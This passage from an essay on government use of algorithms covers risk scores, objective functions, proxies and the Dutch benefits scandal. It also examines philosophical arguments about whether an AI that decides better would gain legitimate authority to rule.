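One of their objections is that systems seldom predict the outcome that matters. A court cares about crime, but its records contain arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. The score in the Grimon and Mills trial predicted removal from home as a stand-in for maltreatment, but the agency itself decides on removals. Haim and Vaithianathan note a similar gap in their county, where the score ignored the facts of the current report even though the legal test for investigating depends partly on those facts.

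Another objection is that people's futures are hard to predict. Researchers often measure a tool's accuracy by comparing one person who went on to offend with one who did not, and asking how often the tool gives the offender the higher score. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools whose results ranged from 64% to 73%. Tools with this accuracy provide useful information about a large group, but many of their predictions about individuals are wrong.

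A defender of these tools can reply that officials have the same problems. A judge without a risk score still has to predict behaviour, still learns only how released defendants behave, and may be less accurate. On this view, the tools should be compared with the officials we have, and rejecting an imperfect tool in favour of a worse judge puts more people in jail needlessly.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan dispute that comparison in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. Governments rarely let one person make important decisions however they like. Because individuals are biased and inconsistent, governments set rules for officials, divide responsibility among them and provide ways to correct mistakes. The proper comparison is therefore between the algorithm and the agency, including its safeguards. Consistency is also not enough, since a coach who always picks runners by the colour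 of their shoes is consistent but has no good reason for the choice.

Field trials resolve some of this because they compare the same agency with and without the tool. Two randomised trials of decision aids in child protection found benefits to children, so a general presumption against prediction looks too strong for such tools. The presumption is easier to defend for systems whose predictions determine the decision. None of the trials tested such a system directly, and the existing estimates for the PSA are unfavourable. It also seems right to put the burden of proof on developers, because the results vary so much. A county that adopted the PSA because of the New York simulation would have been relying on evidence about a different algorithm in a different court.

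### From prediction to policy

Even a perfect prediction of what will happen if officials do nothing does not tell them what to do. Imai and colleagues make this point about risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested if released without bail. The court needs to know how bail would change that likelihood. Take three imaginary defendants:

| Defendant | Risk of rearrest without bail | Risk of rearrest with bail | Effect of bail |
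|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 50% | 50% | None |
| Brown | 30% | 10% | 20 points lower |
| Clark | 30% | 40% | 10 points higher |

A court that follows the risk score will demand bail from Adams, for whom it achieves nothing. It will also treat Brown and Clark alike, although bail prevents Brown from committing a crime and leads Clark to commit one, perhaps because Clark loses a job while finding the money. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that accounts for what would happen under each available decision. The score can also include the regret of having demanded bail from someone who would not have committed a crime without it.

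Such a score requires knowing what would happen to each defendant both with and without a bail demand, but researchers can observe only one of these outcomes. They therefore have to compare similar people whom judges treated differently, and the comparison fails if the judges saw something that the researchers did not. Utah suited this method because the judges decided from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files, but few policy choices are documented this completely.

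The problem is the same for whole programmes. Suppose that 60% of the people who join a training scheme find work within a year. If 55% of participants would have found work anyway, the scheme helped only 5%. A model could predict very accurately which participants will find work without measuring how little the scheme achieves.

People also adjust to new policies, so a statistical pattern that holds under one policy may break down under another, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. The bail simulation assumed that defendants would behave as they had before. If New York had adopted the model's rule openly, defence lawyers would have learned which facts raised the score, and police officers might have changed which charges they brought. A general rule causes more of this than a ruling in one case because it gives everyone a reason to adapt.

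Almost all the evidence so far comes from rulings on single cases. These are easier to study because a court handles thousands of them, each has an outcome within a year or two, and researchers can randomly choose which ones get algorithmic advice. Some systems have allocated resources on a larger scale, such as Eva, which Greece used in 2020 to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19. But a government sets its pension age or epidemic strategy only a few times in a generation, under conditions that never quite repeat. Even a hundred comparable decisions would be thin evidence that a system is safe, and it may go out of use before it makes that many.

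### What more capable AI changes

The algorithms in these trials were simple. The PSA adds up points for nine facts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use employ old statistical methods and little machine learning. General AI ability has risen very fast. The strongest systems of late 2026 have little in common with the PSA, so a disappointing trial of it is weak evidence against them.

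In one of these studies, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts about each Wisconsin defendant that the PSA used and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was less accurate than the judge and chose bail needlessly far more often. A current model might well do better, but part of the result has little to do with ability. The researchers told the model to release a defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high" and to demand bail if the risk of misconduct was too high, but they didn't define either threshold. Any model given those instructions, however capable, would have to decide for itself how many needless bail demands one prevented crime is worth.

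More capable models do remove some of the human advantage. The worker who reads a new allegation, or the judge who reads a police officer's account of an arrest, has had information that a points score could not use. Language models can read such documents, and Imai and colleagues used one to turn the officers' statements into data for their analysis. A capable model would probably also have noticed the error behind the small-schools programme, in which officials looked at the best schools but not the worst. Governments could gain a good deal from advisers that read all the evidence and rarely make such mistakes.

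It is harder to infer that the same systems would choose better policies. Much of the fastest progress has come in mathematics and programming, where a system can quickly test whether an answer works. The effects of a housing policy emerge over years, mixed with those of interest rates and migration, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. More intelligence cannot reveal what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, because no record of that can exist. But it can help people find cases where chance has already created a fair comparison, as it did among New York's judges, and design new comparisons.

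To test the premise directly, a government could let an AI system write the rules for a job-training scheme in some randomly chosen districts, let officials write them in others, and compare employment after several years. It would need enough districts to rule out luck, and it would have to decide beforehand whether a low-paid job counts as a success. The trials described here tested only whether advice improved decisions under rules that people had already made.

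## Who decides what counts as a better outcome?

An algorithm that chooses between policies needs a way to rank their results. Its designers usually write an objective function for this, a formula that defines which results count as better and by how much.

Suppose that a health ministry has two plans for an epidemic. Policy A keeps schools closed for longer and would lead to 100 deaths and 2 million lost school days. Policy B would lead to 140 deaths and 1 million lost school days. Everyone accepts these forecasts. To choose between the plans, an algorithm also needs to know how many lost school days are as bad as one death. If we call that number *w*, the algorithm can calculate

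loss = (*w* × deaths) + lost school days

and recommend the policy with the smaller loss. With these invented figures, the answer depends on *w*:

| Value of *w* | Loss under A | Loss under B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 million | 2.4 million | B |
| 25,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | Neither |
| 50,000 | 7.0 million | 8.0 million | A |

Policy A saves 40 lives but loses a million school days, or 25,000 days for each life saved. So it is better only if one death is worse than losing 25,000 school days, which is roughly the entire schooling of ten children. More accurate forecasts might change the number of deaths or lost days, but the ministry couldn't use them to work out what *w* should be.

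The ministry could base *w* on data about people's preferences, by running a survey or studying how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. But such research only describes the values people hold. The ministry would still have to decide whether to adopt the average answer, and whether to ask the pupils who would miss school or only their parents.

A minister who picks policy A without any formula makes the same trade-off, probably without noticing its size. A language model that recommends A also makes it, although nobody gave the model a value of *w*. If designers write down the objective function and publish it, other people can at least see the trade-off and object to it.

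### What else the formula has to settle

Consequentialists can accept all of this. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) express the theory as a formula that selects the action with the highest expected value. They point out that reasonable people can disagree about how valuable the outcomes are, how likely they are and how much the distant future matters. They still think the theory is useful for criticising narrower standards, but call any choice of values "inherently contested and political".

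One such choice is whose gains and losses to include. In Card and Smith's discussion of bank loans, the common tests of an algorithm's fairness cover only the people who apply, although the decisions also affect others. The ministry's formula similarly leaves out parents who lose work because they have to look after their children, and people in neighbouring countries who catch the disease.

The designers must also decide how far ahead to look. Missed schooling may do most of its damage decades later, when the pupils earn less than they would have. Economists often discount future losses, counting them for a little less with each year of delay. An official who thinks one death is as bad as 20,000 lost school days prefers policy B. But if the harm of a lost day comes 30 years from now and the algorithm discounts it by 3% a year, each lost day counts for only 40% as much. One death is then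 as bad as 50,000 lost days, and the algorithm recommends A. Card and Smith doubt that there is a good moral reason to discount people's well-being just because it lies in the future, but they accept that discounting is hard to avoid in practice because distant consequences are difficult to predict.

Adding up losses can also hide who bears them. A million lost school days could mean one day each for a million pupils or 100 days each for 10,000 pupils, and the ministry's formula treats these as equally bad. If the designers squared each pupil's lost days before adding them up, the concentrated loss would count as 100 times worse than the spread-out one. If they raised the days to the power of 1.5 instead, it would count as ten times worse. They can't determine which power to use from mathematics or data.

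Expected values hide risk in much the same way. A policy that is certain to cause 100 deaths has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 99% chance of causing 50 and a 1% chance of causing 5,050. A cautious government might refuse the gamble, while another might take it because it will probably save 50 lives. Designers who tell the algorithm to minimise expected deaths have decided that the difference in risk doesn't matter.

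Even when people agree on a goal, designers need to give the algorithm a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Lost school days are an imperfect proxy for lost education, since a day of good remote teaching does less harm than a day with no teaching. An algorithm that minimises lost school days may therefore do so without reducing lost education. For example, if the ministry's records count any opening as a school day, the algorithm might recommend opening every school for an hour each morning. An official under pressure might do the same, but a system that searches through far more policies is more likely to find such a loophole.

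Such mistakes can be hard to spot once the algorithm makes the decisions. Card and Smith note that when a single policy replaces many human decision-makers, fewer people can notice a harmful pattern and try to change it. A single policy also worsens the selective labels problem, because researchers can no longer compare lenient decision-makers with strict ones.

### Is it enough to beat a small group of people?

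McEvoy responds to disputes over outcomes by arguing that an AI system need only decide better than small groups of people do. She also suggests using computer simulations to estimate what would have happened under the alternatives.

McEvoy's reply works when the system's policy is better in every respect. Suppose a panel of officials chose policy A, and an algorithm found another policy that would lead to 90 deaths and 1.5 million lost school days. The algorithm's policy would be better than A whatever the value of *w*. The reply can also work when people disagree about *w* but still rank the policies the same way. If some citizens set *w* at 30,000 and others at 100,000, all of them prefer A to B. McEvoy also points out that in many cases the better outcome is obvious, such as peace rather than war or high employment rather than low.

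But suppose the panel chose A and the algorithm chose B. The algorithm beat the panel only if *w* is below 25,000, and people may disagree about whether it is. A simulation could confirm that B led to 40 more deaths and saved a million school days, but it couldn't show which result was better. McEvoy concedes that people would still have to agree on this, but she answers that if we can't easily tell whether the system chose the best option, we can't easily tell that it did any meaningful damage either. That doesn't follow, because 40 more deaths are serious damage even if the extra schooling was worth it.

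The difficulty also affects the proof McEvoy requires before governments have a duty to consult a system. Governments can verify that a system forecasts deaths and lost school days well without anyone agreeing on values. But to show that it chooses well between policies like A and B, they need a way to score the choices, and the score depends on *w*.

### Should machines evaluate at all?

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that people, not machines, should make evaluations. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that labels images. It might describe a picture as taken indoors and showing a man and a black bag. It might also label the man "suspicious" or "dangerous", which combine a description with a judgement, or "bad", which is only a judgement. Robbins would allow only the descriptions and have a person decide whether what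 they describe is suspicious.

His main practical reason is that nobody can check how well a machine evaluates. In a 2021 interview with Delta, a news site at Delft University of Technology, he compared using a security camera to flag loitering with using one to flag suspicious people. If a system flags anyone who stays within a two-metre area for more than two minutes, a person can watch the recording and see whether it was right. But nobody can tell from a recording whether someone was really suspicious, so we can't say how often a system that flags suspicious people succeeds. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), he argues that it is unethical to use an algorithm outside testing if we don't know how successful it is. He contrasts this with software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Doctors can find out whether the patient was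 having one, so we can count the software's mistakes.

Robbins also argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and that they should not be in a position to change our values. He adds that we judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and that current AI cannot provide them.

In the epidemic example, the forecast that policy B will lead to 140 deaths is a description that events can prove wrong, while the claim that B is better is an evaluation. On Robbins's view, the algorithm could supply the forecasts, but officials would have to choose between the policies. But if parliament had already set *w* at 30,000, anyone could check by arithmetic that A has the smaller loss. So his argument about checking is much stronger against systems that supply their own weights than against systems that apply weights chosen by people.

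On its own, the argument would also rule out evaluations by ministers, because nobody can check those against the facts either. Robbins has to rely on his other reasons to explain why a minister may evaluate and a machine may not. His point about moral agency does not depend on how capable the machine is. His point about considerations has become weaker, because language models can now write detailed arguments for their recommendations, and readers can assess those arguments on their merits. But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

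### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, are more hopeful that officials can weigh values systematically, and they propose a five-step procedure. Officials first measure how a system affects people's well-being, using standard questionnaires about mood, life satisfaction and sense of purpose. They then weigh the harms against the benefits and check that the system is accurate, fair, lawful and explainable. Next, they discard any option that is clearly worse than another. If they still can't decide because basic values conflict, the people affected deliberate and vote.

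The worked example draws on two Dutch cases. Between 2014 and 2020, the government used a system called SyRI to link data from several agencies and detect welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that SyRI violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not properly balance privacy against preventing fraud. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The accusations caused financial ruin and great distress, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. De Fine Licht and Folland find similar faults in both cases, including opaque models and variables that acted as proxies for personal characteristics. In the childcare case, families also lacked a way to appeal.

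Officials weigh a harm by scoring it from 1 to 5 on severity, how avoidable it was, and whether it would have happened without the system. De Fine Licht and Folland suggest scores of 5, 4 and 5 for the Dutch harms. They conclude that the harms were of high ethical concern and outweighed modest gains in efficiency.

That conclusion is surely right, but their published formula doesn't support it. Their scoring key gives high scores to harms that were avoidable or unique to the system, yet the formula multiplies severity by six minus each of those scores. The Dutch harms therefore come to 5 × (6 − 4) × (6 − 5) = 10, out of a possible 125. An equally severe harm that was bound to happen anyway would get the full 125. This is evidently a slip, because another example in the same paper reverses the scales, which would give the Dutch harms a score of 100. But an agency that copied the key and the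 formula into its software would have rated the ruin of thousands of families as a minor harm.

The formula also divides every benefit by 1.5, because many philosophers think that harming someone is worse than failing to provide an equally large benefit. De Fine Licht and Folland chose 1.5 by adjusting the number until it gave consistent results across well-known philosophical examples, and they advise agencies to refine it. The number chosen can determine whether a system passes. A system with a harm of 80 and a benefit of 100 fails at 1.5, because the benefit shrinks to about 67, but passes at any number below 1.25.

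They acknowledge that the Dutch example illustrates the framework but doesn't validate it. We now know what went wrong, but an official assessing SyRI in 2014 would have had to foresee the harms before scoring them. An official who worried mostly about fraud might have given those harms low scores.

The framework is more convincing when it stops short of a total score. De Fine Licht and Folland imagine a city that has four ways to allocate public housing:

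- a very accurate model that uses people's social media data without their consent
- a slightly less accurate model that is easier to understand and uses only data people agreed to share
- a simple points system that is less accurate still but treats groups equally
- the existing queue

The city can reject the queue because other options are both more accurate and more equal. It can also reject the most accurate model, which uses social media data without consent. That rejection already relies on a moral choice, since somebody decided that no gain in accuracy could justify using the data. The city can't choose between the two remaining options by calculation, so it has to ask the people affected.

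### Public goals and technical means

Sætra's proposal would leave such choices to the public and the rest to AI. In the epidemic example, parliament could debate the value of *w*, vote on it and publish it. The algorithm could then look for the policy with the smallest loss. This would clearly improve on Poland's job centres, where the ministry adjusted the formula out of public view. The proposal works best where people already agree on the goals. Card and Smith give the example of medicine, where almost everyone wants to save lives and reduce suffering, and researchers can test treatments in carefully supervised trials.

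In most other areas, people care about the means as well. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy C that leads to only 100 deaths and no lost school days. The policy tracks everyone's phone and confines anyone who has been near an infected person. On the ministry's formula, C is better than A or B for every value of *w*. Parliament could penalize surveillance in the formula or forbid it, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. To keep control of the values, legislators would have to anticipate every method they might object to. Scholars of public administration had already run into similar trouble when they tried to separate politics from administration.

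People also work out what they value by looking at actual options. A legislator might vote to set *w* at 50,000, then have doubts after learning that this would close the schools for a year. If the algorithm's policy took effect automatically, the legislator would have no chance to reconsider before the schools closed.

A better approach would be for the algorithm to present several policies with their forecast results and let elected representatives choose among them. The representatives wouldn't have to agree on *w* in advance, and they could reject policy C when they saw how it worked. This also fits Robbins's view, because the algorithm would describe the options and leave people to evaluate them.

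But whoever designs the list still has a good deal of power. There may be thousands of possible policies, too many for anyone to read. If the measures covered everything that matters, the algorithm could safely leave out any policy that does worse than another on every measure. But if they leave out loneliness, the algorithm may drop a policy that would have kept old people in touch with their families, because another one scores slightly better on deaths and schooling. Representatives therefore need to be able to add measures and ask for options that aren't on the list, and they need advisers who know enough to suggest them.

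### Officials who push back

Better objective functions would not fully satisfy Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025), he argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose, while judges block some orders. This is frustrating, but it protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. An algorithm that carries out its instructions perfectly offers no such protection. Livermore calls a state that has lost this internal resistance an "algoarchy". He doesn't think keeping humans in the loop is enough to prevent one if they are isolated workers clicking "approve".

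Livermore applies the argument to Albania, whose government has announced that an AI system will select all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, in order to eliminate corruption. He thinks this may be a defensible use of algorithms, because corruption is a recognised problem in the country and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. But contracts can also help to bring emerging communities into the political system, and local officials can use them to build alliances that challenge the governing coalition. An algorithm might not be able to distinguish these uses from steering a contract to an official's relative.

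A defender of the system could reply that if parliament wants to support emerging communities, it should write this into the criteria, where everyone can see it. That would be more honest than relying on officials' discretion. But the governing coalition will usually control the criteria, and it has little reason to help its future rivals. Livermore's worry is therefore partly about who writes the objective function, and a vote in parliament doesn't remove it.

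His argument is weaker as a defence of existing institutions. People staffed the Dutch tax authority throughout the childcare benefits scandal, and it still wrongly accused thousands of families. A court outside the agencies that used SyRI stopped it. Friction can also protect bad arrangements, for example when officials stall a reform that voters chose. A government most needs to preserve the ability of people outside its control to contest an objective function and get it changed, which doesn't require every official to keep their current discretion.

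A consequentialist can agree, since a state that nobody can resist may one day do enormous harm. But that harm would be very hard to include in the loss calculation because it depends on who governs decades from now and what they do, while the savings from automating a permit office will appear in next year's budget. Livermore expects the pressure to use algorithms in more areas to grow as the algorithms improve.

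## Does deciding better give a right to decide?

Suppose parliament has voted on how to weigh deaths against lost school days, and for ten years an algorithm's epidemic policies have worked better by that standard than those of every panel of officials. The government now wants to make the algorithm's orders legally binding, so a café owner who stays open after being ordered to close would be fined. She may agree that the algorithm chooses better epidemic policies than she would and still ask what gives it the right to command her.

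### Arneson's case against a right to rule

Richard Arneson, one of the instrumentalists introduced earlier, would reply that nobody else could meet her demand either. She might obey a parliament because citizens elected it by using their equal right to vote, but Arneson thinks that this right also depends on its results. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a short handout on a paper he published in 2004, sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

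1. If a right gives someone significant power over other people's lives, only the good it does can justify it.
2. A right to an equal say in making the laws gives its holder power of this sort.
3. A basic right holds whether or not it does any good.
4. Therefore, nobody has a basic right to an equal say.

Most of the dispute is over the first premise. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) uses an example to make this way of thinking attractive. Five strangers in danger high on a mountain have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers, and the other two are novices who demand an equal vote on the route because everyone's life is at stake. Arneson thinks the novices have no right to one, because their votes would lead to worse decisions and serious harm to the others. He thinks the same if the slope is gentle and a mistake would mean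 only broken bones, or if the descent takes the rest of their lives. He also supposes that the novices may untie themselves and go down alone, so the climbers are not overruling them for their own good.

In a second example, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and the sunbathers can save everyone only if they follow the orders of the few who have lifeguard training. Each sunbather has a duty to help, and therefore a duty to obey. Arneson thinks citizens have a similar duty to support a government that works well, because people come to great harm without one. On his view, citizens would have to support an undemocratic government if no other kind could work well.

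He doesn't conclude that experts have a right to rule. Experts might pass better laws and still leave people worse off, because voting may encourage public spirit and a willingness to cooperate. Arneson himself supports democracy for its results. In *Debate*, an earlier defence of his view, he judges a form of government by its results over time, compared with those of the feasible alternatives. So he would need to know not only the algorithm's record on epidemics but also what happens to a country whose citizens stop making such decisions.

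The mountain example is persuasive partly because everyone on the rope wants to reach the bottom alive, so it is clear what makes a guide competent. Citizens, however, disagree about what policy should achieve. Arneson sees this difficulty in epistocracy. A test that is neutral between views of justice can find people who are knowledgeable and good at strategy, but they may use those skills for bad ends. He says we have no idea how to test for knowledge of justice itself. We have the same problem when we test an algorithm.

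### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave results a different role. He held that an authority should serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority binds a person if she would probably follow the reasons that apply to her better by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Before anyone gives her an order, the café owner already has reasons to avoid infecting her customers, to earn a living and to pay her staff.

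*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory to government AI. It distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. If the algorithm forecasts that infections will double, its track record may give the owner good reason to believe the forecast. Raz's thesis is about when the algorithm's order to close would also give her a reason to do so.

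Raz thought a legitimate order replaces a person's own assessment of the reasons behind it, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Suppose the owner would judge correctly whether to close on 70% of days, and the algorithm on 90%. If she obeys it only when she agrees, she will do what she would have done anyway and still be right on 70% of days. Unless she can tell which of the algorithm's orders are mistaken, she benefits only by following the ones she disagrees with.

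An authority can also pass the test by coordinating people. Closing one café achieves little if the rest of the street stays open, so its owner may have reason to follow a common timetable even if a better one is possible. However intelligent an algorithm is, it can't coordinate people if they all ignore it.

The thesis gives McEvoy and Sætra less support than it seems to. It compares the algorithm with the café owner's own judgement, not with other possible rulers, so an algorithm and a panel of officials could both meet its test. A government that wanted to replace the panel with the algorithm would need a further argument. Authority can also vary from person to person. Raz gave the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may have no duty to follow the government's rules on drug safety. An epidemiologist who owned a café might likewise have no duty to obey the algorithm, although the state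 would want to fine every owner who stayed open.

Raz added an independence condition, under which an authority binds people only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for themselves. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, treats this condition and the justification thesis as the two parts of his account of legitimate authority. An order to isolate after exposure to a dangerous disease would probably satisfy the condition, because other people's lives depend on getting it right. An order to marry a particular person would not, even if an algorithm had accurately predicted that this marriage would lead to the happiest life. A system that assigned every unemployed person to a career would be a harder case, since people care about both getting a good job and choosing it.

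The condition concerns what individuals should decide for themselves, so how it applies to policy choices is less clear. A people might also have matters it should decide for itself, such as how many lost school days to accept for each life saved. If so, Raz's theory would give it a reason to keep those choices, however well the algorithm made them. But a citizen who loses the vote on that question hasn't decided it for herself, so the argument is incomplete without an account of how people can govern themselves together.

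People must also be able to tell whether an authority passes the test. Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that, on Raz's view, a person is justified in following directives only if she can form reliable beliefs about whether their source is legitimate. Placani thinks this condition causes problems for the theory. The algorithm could be right and still fail the condition. Its ten-year record would help to meet it, as long as the café owner could check the record or trust someone who had.

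Other critics think Raz left something out. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Marmor, in *Authority Equality and Democracy*, argues that an authority's legitimacy also depends on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power. The problem is visible in Stone and Mittelstadt's example of the shrewd investor, whose hopeless friend would do better by obeying her. Raz could answer that people should manage their own savings, even badly. But even if the friend didn't care about deciding for himself, he would be foolish to ignore her instructions but would not be wronging her, and she would have no right to enforce them. A government, however, claims both that citizens do wrong when they disobey and that it may punish them.

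### Estlund's question to the expert

David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" concerns the same gap. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but she has no right to padlock his fridge. In his book *Democratic Authority*, Estlund shows how easily people who judge governments by results can arrive at epistocracy. Put simply, the argument is:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how people made them.
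2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. Those who know better should, for that reason, have authority over the rest.
4. Therefore, the few should rule.

Anyone who bases legitimacy on good results has already accepted the first premise. The second is hard to deny, and would be even harder to deny if an algorithm knew better than everybody. Estlund accepts the first two premises but rejects the third.

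He rejects it because he thinks power over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A point of view is qualified, roughly, if it is reasonable, so a racist's objection to racial equality doesn't count. Reasonable people disagree about who is politically wise, just as they disagree about religion. Even if one church were right about everything, its members couldn't justify ruling non-believers on that ground. Likewise, a citizen who gives schooling more weight than the algorithm's objective function does could reasonably deny that the algorithm knows best.

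Results still matter in Estlund's theory. He wants a procedure that all qualified people could accept and that tends to make better decisions than chance would, and he argues that democracy is such a procedure. If the algorithm reduced deaths, lost schooling and everything else that citizens worry about, it would be hard to object reasonably to its judgement. Its defenders might then say that anyone who still refused to accept its authority was unqualified. Estlund would have to explain how a person can reasonably refuse a ruler whose judgement she has no reason to doubt. He would also have to say what happens if a reasonable person, perhaps Arneson, rejects the requirement that all qualified people could accept the procedure.

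Arneson discusses a similar argument, which the philosopher David Copp stated without endorsing. Arneson also denies that knowledge creates a claim to rule, but his reason is that expert rule may have bad effects. If it had none, he would have no objection, but Estlund would still want a justification that the people ruled by the experts could accept.

In later work, Estlund made more room for competence. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) considers a possible right against "asymmetrical subjection", in which some people have legal power over others who have no equal power over them. In a democracy, a majority can overrule any citizen, but any two citizens have equal power over each other. Giving experts extra votes would end that symmetry. Estlund compares this right with the right not to have others interfere in one's choices for one's own good. The right against such interference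 has limits, since parents may overrule young children, and the right against asymmetrical subjection seems to have limits too, since children can't vote.

Estlund doesn't think a difference in ability is enough to justify interference, so he would not be persuaded by a defender of the algorithm who might say that we are all children compared with it. The person who loses control must also fall below some level of competence, which is why a brilliant adult may not run the life of a merely sensible one. On this view, a better algorithm doesn't make adult citizens incompetent, but it does mean that more is lost through their incompetence. Estlund also thinks people have a much weaker claim to vote as they like than to live as they like, because votes affect everybody. He doesn't say where the threshold of competence lies. He insists only that supporters of democracy owe an answer to the argument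 from competence, even if they value democracy for its equality or self-government.

### A ruler with no social rank

Lechterman's imagined AI ruler, an "algocrat" that has read everything people have put into digital form, helps test those defences. Someone who values democracy for its results can object that current AI is biased and easy to hack, or worry that a future system would manipulate people. Lechterman replies that these objections would no longer apply if engineers solved the problems.

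Supporters of democracy often appeal to equality, arguing that giving some people more political power implies that they are wiser or worthier than the rest. Lechterman doubts that this applies to the algocrat, because everyone would agree that it was more intelligent, and it wouldn't live among us or expect privileges. Citizens would also be politically equal to one another, since none of them would have any power.

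The philosopher Niko Kolodny has developed a detailed account of democracy as a form of social equality. Arneson explains in a footnote that Kolodny's ideal requires citizens to have equal influence, but allows that influence to be zero. If a random process that no citizen controlled settled every policy, no citizen would be above another. The algocrat isn't random, but it would leave citizens equal in the same way. It might even protect equality better than voters do. Arneson describes a version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland in which Catholics can vote and speak freely, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them. A ruler that prevented this would bring citizens closer to being equals.

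Equality may still explain why citizens should obey democratic laws. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, examines the common view that we have a duty to obey at least some of them because they come from a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. If the café owner breaks such a law, she puts her own judgement above that of her equals. Disobeying the algocrat may still put her customers at risk, but it doesn't defy a decision she and her equals made together. So a ruler without rank can avoid creating a hierarchy and still lack one source of authority that a parliament has.

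### The people behind the algorithm

Lechterman stipulates that the algocrat follows its own judgement, but real systems have owners who can retrain them, engineers who choose what they optimise and officials who decide when to use them. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that our relations with a bot have so far been relations with the people who design or deploy it, though he thinks generative AI may change this. Stone and Mittelstadt raised the same issue about the company behind COMPAS.

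Estlund's account of asymmetrical subjection explains what is wrong with unequal control. He notes that some people can have more power over the laws than others, or be less subject to them. A foreign company that maintained the epidemic algorithm might be in both positions. Its engineers could change the rules for every café in the country without ever having to follow them, much like the officials of a colonial power. Some uses of an algorithm would be less troubling. Estlund points out that choosing street names affects what happens without obviously giving anyone power over others, unlike setting speed limits, which the police enforce.

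A government could try to remove this inequality by making the algorithm impossible to change. No living person would then control it, but its designers would have fixed the rules for everybody after them, and nobody could correct its mistakes. Review can prevent very large losses, as in the earlier epidemic example, so outcomes alone give the government a strong reason to let somebody intervene.

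If only a few people can intervene, they have the kind of power the egalitarian objects to. Citizens could instead share control through elected representatives, who could change the algorithm's objective function or switch it off, and through courts, which could stop it from breaking the law. That would largely answer the objection from equality, but the algorithm's legitimacy would then come mostly from democratic control rather than from its lack of social rank.

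*Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that people who exercise power in an institution should have the authority to do so, and that otherwise we can't collectively determine our own affairs.

### Does self-government survive?

Lechterman thinks his ruler may be unable to provide self-determination. Even if the ruler served our interests perfectly, its policies would not come from us, and we might feel alienated from the society it created. He admits that nobody knows how much this matters, and that many people might give up self-government to greatly reduce injustice.

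Democracy may not provide self-government in the first place. Estlund thinks it does not free people from the will of others, because a voter who loses has to live under a law that other people chose. Some readers of Jean-Jacques Rousseau claim that she still obeys only herself, since the majority has discovered the "general will", which she shares. Estlund replies that in Rousseau's theory voting is only a way to find out what the general will is, and that an oracle could do the same. A sufficiently good algorithm would be such an oracle, so if obeying the general will makes people free, they could be free without ever voting.

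Lovett and Zuehl offer a better defence in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. They address the objection that autonomy means important features of your life are up to you, whereas a citizen has only a say in what the group decides. They reply that citizens can jointly author their political affairs. If five friends write a play together, each is an author, even though the others could have outvoted any of her suggestions. If they instead ask a machine to write the play from their diaries, they may like it more than anything they could have written, but they won't be its authors.

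Citizens ruled by the algocrat lack joint authorship of its policies, even if it never makes a mistake. But joint authorship allows a good deal of delegation. The friends would still be authors if they used a machine to check the spelling, and probably if it suggested scenes that they discussed and rewrote. Similarly, citizens can be joint authors of an epidemic policy when their representatives choose among options that an algorithm has found. Their claim to authorship would be weaker if the representatives approved whatever the algorithm recommended, and they would have almost none if their grandparents had given it the power to decide through a single referendum.

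Citizens therefore need to be able to change their minds. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* holds that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation by a community of relative equals. It accepts AI as a tool that helps people discover what they think, but argues that making its conclusions binding would disempower them and undermine their self-respect. This is too sweeping if it covers every binding use, because a parliament gives up very little when it lets an algorithm set the timing of traffic lights and can take the job back next week.

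The appeal to self-government does better on Lechterman's test than the appeal to equality, but it isn't absolute. Giving up joint control of tax policy for a slight rise in income would be a poor exchange, but refusing to give up some of it to end a famine would be hard to defend to the people starving. Instrumentalists who count joint authorship as a good outcome would disagree with its other defenders mainly about whether enough other goods can always make up for losing it.

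### Rulers that people can't assess

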